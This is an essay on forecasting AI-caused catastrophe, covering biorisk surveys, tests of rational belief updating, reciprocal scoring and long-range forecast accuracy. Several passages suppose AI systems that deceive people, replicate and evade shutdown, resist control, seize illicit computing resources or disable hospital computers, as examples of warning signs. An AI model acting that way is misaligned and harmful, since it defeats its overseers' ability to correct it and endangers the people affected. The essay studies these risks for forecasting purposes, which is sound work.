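In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalists to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if language models reached certain abilities. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh reposted.

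The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. When asked to assume that by early 2026 AI had matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems, the median expert put it at 1.5%. The generalists gave similar answers. To be consistent, someone who held both of these views could give AI at most a 20% chance (0.3%/1.5%) of passing the test by that date. This fits the other forecasts, because the median respondent didn't expect AI to pass until after 2030.

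*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's summary, reports that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. Most respondents had thought this was at least five years away, but it happened before the study was published. The respondents had also said in advance what they would believe if it happened.

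The institute doesn't appear to have published new forecasts from the same people. But *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes a later survey, which the institute began planning in August 2025, of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The respondents forecast nearly the same event in the same year, though the definition was slightly broader and also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%. If the first panel's conditional forecasts were a good guide to how such people would react, the second panel should have started near 1.5%.

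This looks like a broken promise, but it may not be one. The two panels may have had few members in common, and some of the second panel may not have known about o3's result. Others may have thought that safeguards had improved. In the first study, the median expert's forecast was 1.25% in a scenario where AI gave half of all non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, but it fell to 0.4% if AI companies made their safeguards harder to bypass and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Experts weren't told what safeguards to assume when they answered the question about the virology test. They may also have been impressed by the idea of AI passing the test, and less impressed once it had passed and nothing terrible followed. That would be the damaging explanation, and only new forecasts from the original respondents could show whether it is right.

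*We Don't Know How Concerned Experts Are*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the institute invited 1,500 experts to the first panel and only 46 completed the survey, perhaps because the experts had been told to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. The low response rate is a good reason not to treat 0.3% as the view of the whole profession, but it matters less for a test of whether those 46 people do what they said they would.

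The later survey came closer to a proper test. Active Site, a nonprofit, was running a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted basic laboratory tasks, some with language models and the rest with only the internet. Before the results were known, the institute asked its 77 forecasters to predict them and to say how different results would change their forecasts of an outbreak. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with language models to complete all the core tasks, and 12% of those without. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant.

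Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Their median forecast of an outbreak had fallen from 0.3% to 0.2%, with 26 lowering their forecasts, 30 keeping them the same and 9 raising them. The drop makes sense, because AI had turned out to be less helpful than they expected. But Parry and colleagues report group medians, which can't show whether any one person's forecast changed as much as that person had said it would. The 30 who didn't change their forecasts may have said beforehand that the trial was irrelevant to them, or they may have ignored a result they had called important.

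The forecasters saw each other's predictions along with the results. Their opinions became noticeably more alike, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from the trial and how much from seeing what others predicted. It would be cleaner to reveal the results first, collect new forecasts, and only then show the forecasters each other's predictions.

Forecasters in the survey considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026 in which 25% of the novices with language models succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Given that result, their median forecast of an outbreak rose to 0.7%. If somebody runs that trial and gets a similar result, the institute can check whether the forecasters update as they said they would.

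### How much a forecast should move

A forecaster who has made no promises can still show that she is updating badly by changing her mind too much. Someone who is at 20% in January, 10% in March and 25% in May may have had a good reason for each change, but if her updates are rational, she can't keep moving like this forever without learning anything. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) turns this intuition into a test that doesn't require knowing what the right forecast was.

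The *movement* of a series of forecasts is the sum of the squared changes:

movement = (p₁ − p₀)² + (p₂ − p₁)² + …

If a forecaster gives an event probability p, her uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. If she is rational, the expected movement in her forecast over any period equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

The proof is short. For a single change from p to p′, a little algebra gives

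movement − fall in uncertainty = (1 − 2p)(p′ − p)

A rational forecaster can't expect her next forecast to be higher or lower than today's, because if she did, she ought to change today's. So the average of p′ − p is zero, and so is the average of the whole expression. Adding up the changes shows that the same result holds for any number of them.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with someone who forecasts the chance that two coin tosses will both land heads. She starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, she drops to 0% and stays there, for a movement of 0.0625. If it is heads, she goes to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, which equals her initial uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

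Now take a forecaster who gives these five values of P(U) over a year:

| P(U) | Squared change | Uncertainty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | – | 0.1600 |
| 10% | 0.0100 | 0.0900 |
| 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 |
| 12% | 0.0169 | 0.1056 |
| 20% | 0.0064 | 0.1600 |

Her movement over the year is 0.0558, and her uncertainty hasn't fallen, because she is back at 20%. A rational forecaster who starts at 20% can expect a total movement of 0.16 by the time she learns the answer. This forecaster has made more than a third of that movement in one year.

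Even so, this proves very little. The equality holds only on average, and a perfectly rational person can happen to get alternating good and bad news. Under a bound that Augenblick and Rabin derive for a single series, we could reject, at the usual 5% level, the hypothesis that she is rational only if her movement reached about 2.2, which is 39 times her movement so far.

Luck averages out over many series. If 54 forecasters each produced a series like hers, for independent reasons, their total movement would be about 3, the minimum that Augenblick and Rabin recommend for their standard test. The average excess per change would be more than twice its standard error. But as with scores, 54 people reacting to the same two news stories would provide little more evidence than one person.

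Enough data is easier to get from nearer questions. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand forecasters in the geopolitical tournaments, who had followed nearly 300 events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. Forecasters who moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so overreaction seems to be a lasting trait. We can therefore use someone's record on questions that resolve to judge whether to take the swings in her P(U) seriously. Prices on Betfair, a large betting exchange, moved almost exactly as much as they should have once the researchers had removed the noise of rapid trading.

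### Where the movement test goes wrong

Forecasters can move too much because they overreact to news or forget what they knew before, and too little because they ignore news or read it as support for what they already believe. We can't tell from the total which of these is the cause, and the forecaster may instead be reasoning well from a bad starting point. When p is close to zero, the expression above is almost the same as p′ − p, so the test mostly measures whether forecasts tend to rise. Sceptics who started too low and are sensibly correcting themselves will therefore appear to be overreacting.

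Measuring movement by squared changes also misses most of sceptics' updating. Someone who swings between 0.1% and 0.3% triples her risk estimate and then cuts it by two thirds, but each round trip adds only 0.000008 to her movement. She could make about 125 of them before reaching the total that a rational forecaster starting from 0.1% would expect. The theorem also holds if we measure movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence and uncertainty with entropy, as in the calculation of VOI. This version is better for forecasts of extinction, because she passes its expected total on her fourth round trip.

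Random error also adds movement. Augenblick and Rabin found that a small amount makes little difference, but it builds up if organisers ask often. If a forecaster's answers are each off by about three percentage points at random, every change adds about 0.0018. Thirty-six monthly answers would add 0.063, more than the full year of swings in the table. A forecaster whose answers depend on her mood arguably deserves to fail, but the organiser should know whether that is why she is failing.

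Extinction causes a stranger difficulty. The equality is an average over everything that might happen, including the catastrophe, at which point a rational forecast jumps to 100%. Nobody will be around to add that jump to the data. Suppose a forecaster puts P(U) at 20%, spreads the risk evenly over 75 years and hears no news except that each year has passed safely. Her forecast will drift down to zero in steps of about a quarter of a percentage point. The total movement is about 0.0005 and the fall in uncertainty is 0.16, so she looks extraordinarily stubborn, although she has done nothing wrong. The missing movement is all in the one case in five that leaves no records. (Over the first few years this hardly matters, but it is a reason not to accuse anyone of moving too little. Even for ordinary questions, a single series can't show that.)

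The test does not work for forecasts of dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could come from a rational person when nothing limits how far away the possible outcomes are. Many people have moved their expected date for AGI later and then earlier again, but this doesn't by itself show that they overreacted. An organiser who wants to use the test should ask for the probability of AGI by a given year, such as 2035, instead of the expected year.

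Reactions also seem to depend on the strength of the news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, report experiments and market data in which people overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. News about AI is mostly a steady stream of weak evidence, with occasional important developments. The same forecaster might therefore change her forecast a lot from month to month but barely change it when c happens, failing the movement test and breaking her promise for the same reason.

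### Predicting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters a reason to work hard on questions that nobody can score. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) recommend finding people with strong track records, dividing them into two teams that can't communicate, and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median.

If forecasters are rewarded for matching each other, and each expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is a natural one to agree on, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explained. But they could also agree on other answers. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, with a prize if all three give the same answer. They could all say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million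 after serious work. Once they have settled on any of these answers, nobody gains by changing alone.

Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that Anna always does the work and that Bob and Charlie know this. They also assume that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects serious work to lead the others to the same answer. Under these assumptions, Bob and Charlie can win only by doing the work too.

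It is the last assumption that fails for AI. Rosenberg and colleagues' two groups did a great deal of serious work and ended up at 0.12% and 20%. A worried forecaster who believes 20%, and who expects the other team's median to be 0.4%, maximises her prize by writing 0.4%. If she also cares about telling the truth, she will write something in between. In the formal model, her best report is an average of her own belief and her guess about the others, weighted by how much she cares about each. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she reports

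(1 × 20% + 4 × 0.4%) / 5 ≈ 4.3%

which is neither what she thinks nor what she expects anyone else to think. The model avoids this by assuming that each person's best guess about the others is simply her own estimate. Nobody who has followed the argument about AI can believe that.

The choice of teams also determines the answer. Forecasters will converge on a low probability if they have to predict a panel of superforecasters, and on a high one if they have to predict a panel of alignment researchers. Karger and colleagues would choose people with proven accuracy, but we were trying to find out whether such people are the right ones to trust about AI.

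Karger and colleagues discuss several other ways the method could fail. Friends on opposite teams could coordinate their answers, so the teams should be anonymous. A forecaster who has found an obscure but important article might ignore it because she doubts that the other team has seen it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of the other team's 50 members has a 10% chance of finding the article, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it.

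Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004, treats dissenters better. Each person gives her own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the panel predicts that 10% of its members will say AI is a serious threat to human survival, and 20% do. Each of them earns ln(0.20/0.10) = 0.69, while those who said no earn ln(0.80/0.90) = −0.12. People who hold a view tend to think it is more common than others do, so each person can expect her honest answer to score well, even if she knows she is in a minority. Under reciprocal scoring, she would lose money by giving that answer. But Prelec's method rewards honest answers, which can still be badly wrong.

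### Testing the method on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in June 2021 with 1,284 people recruited online. Participants forecast ten quantities for the end of that month, such as Covid-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group competed for prizes based on accuracy. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew its prizes would be drawn at random. The table gives each group's median error relative to the third group's average, in standard deviations, so more negative numbers are better.

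| Group | Median error |
| --- | --- |
| Prizes drawn at random | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | −0.52 |
| Prizes for accuracy | −0.53 |
| The 17 superforecasters | −0.87 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters were practically as accurate as people who tried to match reality, and both groups did better than people offered no prize. On a second measure, which also accounted for people's stated uncertainty, the group offered prizes for accuracy did slightly better (p = 0.03).

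This is encouraging, but the experiment was an easier case than U. The superforecasters were competing for accuracy on questions that resolved within weeks, so they had a reason to forecast what would actually happen, and so did anyone trying to predict their forecasts. If two panels only predict each other on a question that never resolves, neither panel's score depends on the facts.

The second study was closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen excellent forecasters spent two weeks estimating how many Americans would die of Covid-19 in 2020 and 2021, and how eleven policies and two combinations of policies would change those numbers. Each forecaster's bonus depended on the other team's median. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that the government didn't adopt, so the policy questions resemble U in that respect.

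The teams agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020. They expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a strict three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, more than 40,000 that year. Later research supported some of the ranking, including the low positions of contact tracing and a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It found less support for stay-at-home orders, though governments often imposed weaker orders than the one in the question.

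The forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000, but just under 379,000 people died. For 2021 it was about 110,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September. Other models had similar errors for 2020, so reciprocal scoring may not have made the forecasts any worse. The errors also don't show that the ranking of policies was wrong. But two separate teams can agree because they have read the same epidemiological models, in which case they will share those models' errors.

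In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, which differed from their beliefs by 15% on average. This distortion was small, but the forecasters mostly agreed on the subject. It would probably be larger for AI, where a worried forecaster may expect the other team's answer to be a fiftieth of her own.

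### Who predicted their peers well

The 2022 tournament awarded prizes for predicting other participants' forecasts, so it also measured how well each participant understood the others. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that those who predicted their peers best gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source of risk. Karger and colleagues found that people who were very worried about AI overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

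The same pattern would appear if nobody had any insight and everyone assumed that other people agreed with them, so it doesn't show that the lower estimates are more trustworthy. Most participants gave low estimates, so this assumption would make people with low estimates better at predicting their peers. If the group's median is 0.4%, a participant at 0.4% who makes this assumption will predict the median exactly, while one at 20% will be wrong by a factor of 50.

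Looking at participants whose forecasts were far below the median could help separate the two explanations. If they underestimated their peers' forecasts by as much as the most worried participants overestimated them, then everyone was projecting. If they predicted their peers' forecasts well, the error was specific to the worried participants. It would also help to know whether people who predicted their peers well made better forecasts on the 38 questions that have resolved. The institute describes peer prediction as a possible early sign of long-run reliability, and it plans to compare this skill with accuracy as more questions resolve.

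The overestimate does matter for worried participants whose P(U) rested partly on the belief that other informed people shared their concern. They should have lowered their forecasts when they learned that fewer people shared it than they had thought. Someone who had reached 20% purely from arguments about AI would not have this reason to lower her forecast, although she might wonder why those arguments had persuaded so few people.

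### Published medians

In their 2022 proposal, Karger and colleagues wanted to use judgments of this kind to assess much more than P(U), including how informative a question is and how insightful an explanation is. The more often organisers do this, the more previous answers there will be to copy. The tournament's medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters are now easy to find. A new team that has to predict another team's forecast of extinction will look them up and assume that the other team has done the same, just as a quick search led Anna, Bob and Charlie to 100 million. The two teams could agree almost perfectly without anyone having thought about AI, and their agreement would make the published number look more reliable.

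Organisers can reduce the problem by asking about things for which no well-known estimate exists, such as the effect of a particular safeguard, and by keeping the first team's answers secret until the second has finished. They can also combine the method with a check on whether forecasters update as they said they would. If both teams say that P(U) should triple when c happens, but both still report 0.4% after it does, they are probably repeating a number they looked up.

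## Whether skill on nearer questions carries over to catastrophes

A good record on nearer questions is a reason to trust someone's P(U) only if the same skill extends to forecasts decades ahead and on a different subject. In the earlier example, forecaster A's success on one question raised the blended P(U) from 10% to 17% if her skill carried over fully, and left it at 10% if none of it did. Nobody has measured how much skill carries over for AI. The closest evidence comes from political forecasts that took up to 25 years to resolve.

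### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser looked for evidence on the accuracy of long-range forecasts and found little he could use. Most old forecasts came without probabilities, and many were too vague to score. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 is true or false depending on whether a chess computer counts. Even precisely worded forecasts usually lacked a simple baseline to show whether they had been hard to get right. He commissioned a new study of old forecasts, but decided that it didn't justify major conclusions either.

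Muehlhauser's most encouraging figures cover only about a year. In the Good Judgment Project, 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters were on the right side of 50% about as often as they would have been by chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were roughly as accurate at 375 days as at 125. These results are compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, as Muehlhauser observes, but also with a steep decline that starts in the second year.

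In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that Tetlock had kept from 1988 and 1997, which nobody could fully score until 2022. Thirteen people in 1988 and 34 in 1997 had estimated which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also forecast which national borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a fair chance of predicting them. They counted anyone who had worked or published on the subject as an expert.

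The table gives average Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale, where lower is better. The last column gives the score a forecaster would get by knowing in advance how often such changes would happen and assigning every country that probability.

| Subject and period | Experts | Non-experts | Always "no change" | Always the true average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
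| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

Over 25 years, the nuclear experts assigned an average probability of 72% to countries that declared themselves nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't. The non-experts assigned 52% and 13%. A follow-up analysis, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), reports that the nuclear experts did better at any probability threshold a decision-maker might choose for acting. Expertise made no difference on the questions about borders.

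This is evidence that some people can forecast some things decades ahead, but the sample is smaller than it looks. Only three countries changed their nuclear status (India, Pakistan and North Korea), and Pakistan's tests followed India's in the same year. The test of the experts' lead treats 126 comparisons as independent, although they cover only 23 countries and groups, most of them counted six times. If the comparisons for each country or group amounted to a single test, the experts' lead would fall just short of statistical significance.

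Tetlock and colleagues also extended the trend in the scores and estimated that the nuclear experts would still beat a coin flip after a hundred years. That is an easy standard to meet, since always saying "no change" scored 0.12 over 25 years, while always saying 50% scores 0.25 (lower is better).

The forecasts are also very different from P(U). Participants spent about a minute on each country, answered in steps of ten percentage points, and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. A sceptic with an estimate of 0.12% and an AI expert with an estimate of 3% would both have answered zero.

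### Nuclear war as a small version of the problem

In 1997, Tetlock and colleagues also asked people to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The same people had answered nearer questions on a related subject, so this case is much closer to the problem of judging P(U).

| Nuclear weapon used in combat within | Experts on proliferation | Non-experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
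| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

Nobody had used a nuclear weapon by 2022, so the experts, who had forecast proliferation better, also scored better here. But on average they had given 25 years without a nuclear war a probability of 0.89, and the others had given it 0.82, so the outcome favours the experts' forecast by a Bayes factor of only about 1.09. If a war had broken out before 2007, the ranking would have reversed, with a Brier score of 0.85 for the experts and 0.73 for the others (lower is better). For the periods that haven't ended yet, the two groups gave almost the same answers, so knowing which group is better doesn't help in estimating the risk of nuclear war by 2097.

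The correlations give more reason to doubt that skill carries over. People's forecasts of nuclear proliferation had almost no correlation with their forecasts of nuclear war (between −0.07 and 0.15). Those who believed nuclear deterrence is fragile tended to give higher forecasts of war (correlations of 0.55 to 0.77 in absolute value), but that belief did not correlate with forecasts of proliferation. A forecaster could therefore have predicted perfectly which countries would get the bomb without anyone learning whether she was right about deterrence, the belief on which her forecast of war mostly depended.

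With 34 people, the study could have missed a moderate correlation. Still, Rosenberg and colleagues found the same pattern with AI, where two groups with similar expectations of AI's abilities disagreed about what those abilities would lead to.

### From one subject to another

The difficulty of a forecast depends on more than how far ahead it looks. *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, a commentary on the long-range study, points out that we can predict that the continents will eventually rejoin. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the nuclear experts did well because the physics and engineering of a bomb are well understood, whereas the causes of border changes are not. They think someone might reproduce most of the experts' forecasts by asking a few questions, such as whether the country has an active weapons programme, whether it feels that its existence is threatened,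 and whether alliances could reassure it or sanctions could stop it.

Parts of the AI question resemble the proliferation questions, because computing power, spending and test scores follow visible trends, and a specialist can learn which ones matter. Other parts, such as how governments would respond to a dangerous system or what goals it would have, look more like the border questions, and there is less reason to expect expertise to help with them.

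Superforecasters have done less well outside geopolitics. In the 2022 tournament they misjudged questions about hydrogen and AI benchmarks, and participants' accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-run risk. Josh Rosenberg, who runs the Forecasting Research Institute, wrote in the comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* (2026) that he had been "underwhelmed" by the accuracy of typical experts and superforecasters on AI capabilities.

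The people most worried about AI are not necessarily better at forecasting it. Another commenter on the post, who runs a yearly survey of AI forecasts, reported that people who expected advanced AI before 2030 and people who expected it later had done about equally well on the near-term questions. Two well-known forecasters had placed second and third, and others were citing this as a reason to listen to them, but the commenter thought people were reading too much into so few questions.

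### Elections, asteroids and aliens

Narayanan and Kapoor think that a record on other questions, however good, can't support anyone's P(U). In their essay for AI as Normal Technology, they imagine someone who has predicted elections very accurately and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land on Earth within a year. Her record wouldn't make us take this prediction any more seriously, since elections have nothing to do with aliens. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction is just as unlike anything forecasters have been scored on.

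Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the idea of a *reference class*, a set of past events similar enough to the one in question to supply a probability. A car insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids should hit Earth, even though nobody has seen one wipe out humanity, because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well. For AI, people have proposed the extinction of other species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these can be used to estimate whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, and that there is no theory like the physics of asteroids to use instead.

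Intermediate questions are about AI's smaller impacts, which may be a poor guide to catastrophes. Small and large asteroids obey the same physical laws, but a model that copies itself during a test may have little in common with a system that could defeat every government.

Defenders of explicit probabilities reply that someone who refuses to give a number but calls the risk negligible has still made a forecast, in words that nobody can check. Giving numbers lets two people see where they disagree, and it puts their reputations at stake. If AI progress surprises someone year after year, we have reason to discount her claim that it is all hype. Numbers can also expose a mistake that words would hide, such as a P(U) too low to be consistent with the forecaster's own conditional forecasts.

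The two sides disagree less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a good record of forecasting AI milestones is evidence that someone will forecast them well again. They also have no objection to forecasting extinction as an academic exercise. Their objection is to governments restricting people's freedom based on an estimate that nobody can justify to those affected, and a good track record doesn't answer it.

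But they are inconsistent about whether skill carries over. They say that if anyone must use these estimates, they should use the superforecasters' rather than the AI experts', because past research found trained forecasters more accurate than specialists. That research was about subjects like geopolitics, so it shouldn't count in favour of either group by their own argument about elections and aliens.

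The alien example is also extreme, because elections and aliens have nothing in common. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that similarity to past events is a matter of degree. Nearer questions can test some parts of an AI extinction forecast. The figures below are invented, but they multiply to A's 20% and B's 0.12%.

| Step | A | B | A's figure ÷ B's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very capable AI arrives by 2100 | 80% | 60% | 1.3 |
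| If so, it acts against human interests | 50% | 4% | 12.5 |
| If so, people fail to stop it and it kills everyone | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| P(U) | 20% | 0.12% | 167 |

The milestones Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind bear on the first row. If A's record on them were so good that B adopted her 80%, B's P(U) would rise from 0.12% to 0.16%. Questions about whether AI systems deceive people or resist control bear on the second row, and if B adopted A's figure there too, his P(U) would reach 2%. The remaining tenfold difference between A and B comes from their estimates of what happens once AI has turned against people. No safe experiment can test that, though smaller incidents may give some hints.

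So it makes more sense to keep a separate record for each kind of question than to ask whether a forecaster is good overall. Tetlock and colleagues imagine two people in 1997 forecasting whether North Korea would have nuclear weapons in ten years. The first gives the regime a 20% chance of surviving and a 90% chance of getting the bomb if it does. The second says 90% and 20%. Both forecasts imply an 18% chance that the regime survives and gets the bomb. Since it survived and tested a bomb in 2006, both people get the same logarithmic score, even if we score the two parts separately and add them up. But the first understood weapons programmes better and the second understood dictatorships better, so which of them to trust next depends on the subject of the next question.

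### Two frameworks that fit the same history

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more radically that even a perfect reasoner couldn't settle the risk from near-term evidence. It calls a probability *canonical* if all reasonable scientific frameworks would give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The risk from asteroids is canonical because new observations keep bringing everyone's estimates closer together. The essay claims that P(U), the probability of an unprecedented catastrophe, is not canonical.

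The argument starts from two theories, one in which AI ends in disaster and one in which it goes well. If both predict the same history up to the present, the Bayes factor between them is 1, so that history doesn't change their relative odds. A person's conclusion then depends on their prior odds, which depend on which theory seems simpler to them. People used to thinking about AI systems with goals of their own find the disaster easy to describe and the good outcome contrived, while people used to thinking about institutions that adapt find the opposite.

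Averaging over many theories doesn't necessarily help. Suppose that P(U) is 50% if the world is dangerous and 0.1% if it is safe. The odds that the world is dangerous are 32 to 1 under one framework and 1 to 32 under another, so P(U) is 48% under the first and 1.6% under the second. Evidence that is equally likely in both kinds of world doesn't change either figure.

To illustrate the clash, the essay uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who compared building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who answered with a mocking parable about an asteroid that brings immortality. They are an odd choice because they disagree mainly about how to make the decision. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that Bostrom doesn't commit to a P(U) and instead works out what to do for every value from 1% to 99%.

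The essay also goes too far in claiming that even a thousand years of safe AI wouldn't overcome the original odds. If A's 20% by 2100 comes from a constant yearly risk, she gives about a 5% chance of surviving a thousand years, while B gives 98%. A thousand safe years would therefore favour B by 19 to 1. The claim is right only if A thinks the danger begins when AI passes some threshold that it hasn't passed yet. Many worried people think this, and for them the safe years so far are very little evidence about the risk.

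The argument therefore applies only to some disagreements. It covers people who agree about everything up to the moment of catastrophe, such as two people who both expect AI to become powerful and occasionally disobedient but disagree about whether humanity would lose a real conflict with it. It doesn't cover disputes about how fast AI will improve or whether AI systems will work against their operators, because people on each side assign different probabilities to things we will see, such as evaluators finding that AI can replicate and evade shutdown.

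Other disputes fall in between, and a sufficiently surprising warning could settle them. In the example with two kinds of world, one event that is twice as likely in the dangerous kind would raise the first framework's estimate from 1.6% to only 3%. Three independent events, each ten times as likely in the dangerous kind, would raise it to 48%, while the other framework's estimate would end at 50%. One such event might be an AI system taking over computers worth millions of dollars and keeping control of them despite weeks of determined attempts to remove it.

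According to the essay, people with different frameworks will read the warning in opposite ways. If a new AI model finds many unknown security flaws, one reader concludes that AI is outrunning our ability to control it, while another concludes that governments will finally take the danger seriously. Their estimates move apart, and may never converge if enough of the news is like this.

But readers often react in opposite ways because the question is incomplete. Suppose two readers both start at 8% and agree that, after such news, P(U) would be 2% if governments respond strongly and 15% if they don't. The first reader puts the probability of a strong response at 20%, and the second puts it at 80%. When the news breaks, the first goes up to 12.4% and the second goes down to 4.6%. A year later, when everyone can see what governments did, both are at 2% or both are at 15%. A question that included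 the response would have moved them in the same direction. The question-writers left the response out when they dropped "the response is inadequate" from one expert's idea for a conditional tree.

The essay ends with a similar proposal, that the rival camps agree in advance on an event that has to come before the catastrophe and on whether it should raise or lower their estimates. Its example is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. The adversarial collaboration of 2023 tried this and found few such events for the years before 2030. That result is disappointing, but it comes from one group of 22 people and doesn't prove that there are no others.

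The essay also discusses how to define the catastrophe. No finite observation can confirm a "permanent loss of humanity's potential", because humanity might always recover later. That is a good reason to avoid the phrase, but it isn't a problem for U as most of these studies define it, because any survivors could check whether the population had fallen below 5,000 by 2100.

### When a nearer question misleads

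Even a question that everyone accepts as a sign of danger can stop being one, or point the wrong way.

**A warning can change the outcome.** Suppose that in 2028 an AI agent disables the computers of several hospitals and its developer can't stop it for two days. Governments then ban the release of any agent that its developer can't reliably switch off. Forecaster A, who had predicted an incident like this, gets an excellent score. But the incident, by prompting the ban, may also have lowered P(U). If no catastrophe has happened by 2100, B will look right, even though it may have been avoided only because people acted on the warning.

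A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why this is worse for AI than for asteroids. We can estimate how often large asteroids would hit the Earth if nobody intervened, and use that to decide what to do. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and making a system do what they want is part of making a product that sells. Probabilities can still be useful here, although the reader concluded otherwise. Forecasters can give separate estimates for a world with a particular law and a world without it, though we can only ever score one of them.

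**A nearer question can fail to measure what it stands in for.** More than 1,300 people on Metaculus collectively gave a 96% chance to "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant very little, because the question resolves on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. In their view, we can't even infer from exam results whether AI will replace workers, let alone whether it could overpower anyone. The superforecasters in the conditional-tree study found a similar question almost useless for predicting extinction.

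In biology, AI matched a top team of virologists on a written test, but language models later gave novices in a real laboratory no clear advantage. A forecaster who predicted the test result deserves credit for understanding AI progress. But the test was a proxy for AI's ability to help an amateur make something dangerous, and she might have been badly wrong about that ability.

Companies may try to influence the measures used to judge forecasters. The conditional-tree question about deceptive AI can resolve yes if a company's own report calls its model deceptive. If regulators or journalists began to treat that question as an alarm, a company would have a reason to write instead that its model had "described its actions inaccurately". The question might then resolve no, even though the model's behaviour was the same. With benchmarks, a company has a reason to push the result up, because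 it can advertise a high score. It can train its model on problems much like those in the test, which raises the score faster than the ability.

If questions are resolved using companies' own reports, a forecaster who knows how companies word those reports could outscore one who knows how the models behave. Outcomes such as insurance payments after an AI failure are harder to hide or fake, but questions about them usually resolve later.

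### Doing without a trusted number

If skill carries over only in part, a government might look for ways to decide without first choosing a forecaster. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. One of their readers asked whether such policies should also have to be good ones if the risk turned out to be high. That requirement seems right, though it is harder to satisfy.

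Sometimes the choice of forecaster hardly affects the decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting only if P(U) is above 1%. With equal trust in A and B, the blend is about 10%, well above that threshold. To bring the blend below 1%, the government would have to put less than 4.5% of its trust in A. Even if skill carried over fully, B's record on the intermediate questions would have to be better than A's by a Bayes factor of about 22. A few questions are unlikely to provide that, so the government can adopt the rule now. The results of those questions would matter more for a much costlier rule that is worth adopting at 17% but not at 10%.

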